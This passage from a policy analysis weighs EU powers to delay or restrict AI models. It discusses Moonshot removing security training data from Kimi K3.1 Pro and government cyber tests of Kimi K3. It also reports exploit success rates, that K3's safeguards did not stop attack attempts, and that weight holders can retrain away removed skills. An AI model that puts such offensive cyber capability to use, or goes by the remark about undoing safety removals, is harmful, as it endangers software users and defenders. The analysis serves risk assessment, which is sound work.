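| Time until an equal open-weight model appears | Gain from withdrawing the closed model at launch | Gain from withdrawing it after 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 9 weeks | None |
| 4 months (Epoch AI's average) | 17 weeks | 5 weeks |
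| 6.5 months (hacking ability) | 28 weeks | 16 weeks |

These figures favour acting early if the Commission acts at all. They also support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that restrictions mostly buy time. But an open model with the same index score as a closed one may not be equally dangerous, because it may lack the particular skill that made the closed one worrying.

A model can be dangerous even if it is less capable than the leading models. In a test described in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users.

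### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer has to make an open-weight model safer before publishing the weights, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is a rare case in which a company measured the effect of doing so. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the later reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for completing tasks successfully. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

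It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of its choice. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives Moonshot's results for its own models and a Chinese competitor:

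| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open model | 85.7% |

Without the removal, the new model would have gained 57.2 percentage points over the old one. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. This would make little difference to an attacker with a choice of targets. If the results carried over to real attacks and each attempt were independent, the chance of breaking into at least one of two programs would fall from 99% to 96%. Someone with the weights could also retrain the model to recover some of the missing skill, though that takes more data and effort than removing a refusal.

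Moonshot argues in its defence that open models should not extend the frontier of cyber capability, and that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Maier objects that outsiders cannot check this comparison, because it rests on an internal test. If Moonshot's figures are right, though, K3.1 Pro adds little danger compared with V4.1-Flash. A regulator that judged it by marginal risk would probably allow the release, and would face risk creep when the next model came out.

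Moonshot offered both K3 and K3.1 Pro through its own service for a week or two before publishing the weights. That interval is probably the best time to test an open model, and British and American government testers used it for K3. The model came out on 16 July 2026, their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, and the weights were due by 27 July. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, but it never gained full control of the target in 41 exploit tasks, whereas the most capable models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the leading US models, although it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

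Those results were a fair reason not to block K3, but its successor solved 81% of Moonshot's exploit tasks three months later.

The Commission's ordinary procedure would have been too slow for K3.1 Pro. Moonshot announced the model on Friday 23 October. If the Commission had notified Moonshot of a planned restriction that day, the normal ten working days for a reply would have ended on 6 November, two days after the weights came out. The Commission would have had to treat the case as urgent or start the procedure during training.

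### Launches that companies delayed or withheld in the EU

Companies have held back several AI products from the EU since 2024, and people often cite these decisions as a harm caused by regulation. The best-documented cases have little to do with the AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models had not yet taken effect at the time.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Main legal reason |
|---|---|---|
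| Meta AI, an assistant | Meta put off the launch in June 2024 and began a limited version in March 2025 | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones and iPads | It arrived around April 2025, about five months after the US launch | Competition law |
| Llama 3.2 models that process images | Meta's licence of September 2024 excluded people and companies based in the EU | Probably data protection |
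| Sora, a video generator | It arrived in February 2025, nearly three months after the US launch | OpenAI named none |

A company that blames a law for a delayed release may be trying to get the law changed, so its explanation is weak evidence by itself. For Meta AI, the explanation is well supported, because the Irish data protection authority had asked Meta to delay training on Europeans' public posts, and Meta said it could not offer a good service without those posts.

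The evidence is also fairly strong for Apple. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest digital platforms, for delaying Apple Intelligence on iPhones and iPads in the EU. That law's special duties covered Apple's iPhone and iPad software but not its Mac software, and Mac users in the EU could use Apple Intelligence from the start. An objection to the AI Act would have applied to all three devices. Still, the law may not have required the delay, because Apple may have read its duties too broadly.

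For the Llama models, Meta cited only an unpredictable regulatory environment, but reports at the time traced the problem to training on Europeans' data. The same release included text-only models that Europeans could use, which suggests that Meta was not holding models back over a general objection to the AI Act. The evidence is weakest for Sora, because OpenAI also left out the United Kingdom and Switzerland, where the AI Act does not apply, so that law cannot explain the whole delay.

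The AI Act may be delaying releases in ways outsiders cannot see. A company may spend another month on tests without announcing it, and some of those delays will have made a model safer.

### What these delays cost

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much these delays harm European users or firms. The closest evidence comes from Italy, where OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023 after an order from the data protection authority. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those elsewhere in Europe. An early version of their study found that Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, and that more people used tools to get around internet blocks. A later version with more programmers found that less experienced ones briefly did more and better work without ChatGPT, while experienced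 ones became less productive on routine tasks.

A short block can have a small effect, harming some users and helping others. We can infer little from this about a long restriction on a model that does a large share of a firm's work in 2026.

When a model is restricted, users lose the difference between it and the best model they can still get. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on a common index, at 60% of the price. If such a model is a good substitute, a mistaken restriction does users little harm, but a justified one also achieves little, because attackers can switch too. Restricting a safe model and failing to restrict a dangerous one are therefore both most serious when the model is far ahead of its rivals.

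Restricting the release of an open-weight model would also deprive firms of a model they could run themselves, which no government or supplier could switch off. This is one reason Forrester suggests that companies explore running models locally.

### European access to Mythos

Sometimes a company withholds a model from Europe for its own reasons, and European authorities want more access. Anthropic limited its first Mythos model, a preview that had found thousands of software vulnerabilities, to roughly 200 organisations. Heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that most of the early partners were American, though the British AI Security Institute could test the model. EU officials worried that attackers with a similar model might find weaknesses across the region's banks, as Banking Exchange's *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow* reported in May.

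The AI Office had talked to Anthropic by then but had not obtained access to its model. A Commission spokesperson, quoted in LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, promised to secure access "if needed" once the enforcement powers began in August. Meanwhile, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its new model.

At the end of May, Anthropic told the Commission that it would give the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Pisonero Hernández reported in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* that the two sides still had to agree on arrangements for secure access. They also had to agree on how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems. According to Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026),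 the US order then cut ENISA off, while some early testers such as Cisco kept the preview.

The Commission responded that US export controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, three months after its release to selected partners (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*, 2026).

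Anthropic's own caution and the US government's order explain most of this delay, and EU law does not appear to have caused it. It is unclear whether the new powers helped end the delay. In The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), the Commission's spokesperson credits "constructive engagement" with Anthropic.

Those powers would not have solved the whole problem. They let the Commission demand access to evaluate a model, but a bank that wants to find flaws in its software before attackers do needs its own access to the model. Articles 91 to 93 do not let the Commission order a company to supply European customers.

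The Commission wants both safety and access. *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* describes plans for a blueprint for deciding which organisations get powerful models and on what terms, and for a secure platform for testing models by the end of 2026. If the Commission restricts a model like Mythos, it will have a good reason to exempt vetted defenders.

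### Effects outside the EU

The US order removed Fable 5 everywhere because the restriction depended on users' nationality, which Anthropic could not check. An EU restriction would instead depend on where a company offers its model. Companies already block services by country, so a provider could withdraw a hosted model from the EU and keep selling it elsewhere.

This limits how much protection the EU can get. A restriction shields Europeans from harms from using a model, such as manipulation or false medical advice. It does not stop an attacker abroad from using the same model against a European hospital. Suppose 15% of would-be attackers are in the EU and the others keep their access. In the earlier example of a €300 million hold and a €30 billion attack, the probability needed to justify the hold would rise from 1% to 6.7%.

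Safeguards are more likely than withdrawals to spread beyond Europe. Companies adopt EU rules worldwide when a single version of a product is cheaper, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels effect". If the Commission asks for a better filter or less dangerous training data, the provider will often prefer to change the model once for everyone. If the change annoys customers, as Anthropic's new filter did, the provider may apply it only in Europe, which is easy to do with a filter.

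A company could also stay out of the EU market. That is expensive for a provider with many European business customers, and none of the leading American developers seems to have left over the AI Act. A company that earns little in Europe has less to lose. If it published a model's weights elsewhere and excluded Europeans only in its licence, as Meta did in 2024, Europeans could still download the files and attackers could still use them. The EU may therefore have the least influence over some of the releases that are hardest to reverse.

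### Which error is worse for which model

| Kind of model | What favours early action | What favours waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight, clearly more dangerous than existing free models | Nobody can recall the copies | The developer may publish outside the EU anyway |
| Open-weight, no more dangerous than existing free models | Small increases add up over several releases | Attackers already have an equivalent |
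| Hosted, could help with a single severe attack | One successful session may be enough, and few products depend on a new model | Attackers abroad keep access, and defenders may lose it |
| Hosted, may harm users gradually | Users are harmed while researchers study the effect | The provider can still switch the model off |
| Hosted, already built into many products | The cost of a recall keeps growing | A mistake would disrupt many firms at once |

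The case for acting before harm occurs is strongest when an open-weight model would give attackers a capability they don't already have, because published weights can't be recalled and a mistaken hold of a few weeks only postpones the release. The Commission should therefore accept less certain evidence to delay publishing the weights briefly than to recall a hosted model that thousands of firms use. It would still need evidence about the particular model, because holding back one that is weaker than the free alternatives would delay its release for almost no benefit.

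If a hosted model might enable one severe attack, limiting access to vetted users in the first weeks is probably better than fully releasing or blocking it, because defenders can use the model in the meantime.

Waiting is easiest to justify when the model is hosted and the suspected harm is gradual. If the model is already part of many products, the Commission could ask for a phased withdrawal, which would give firms time to switch.
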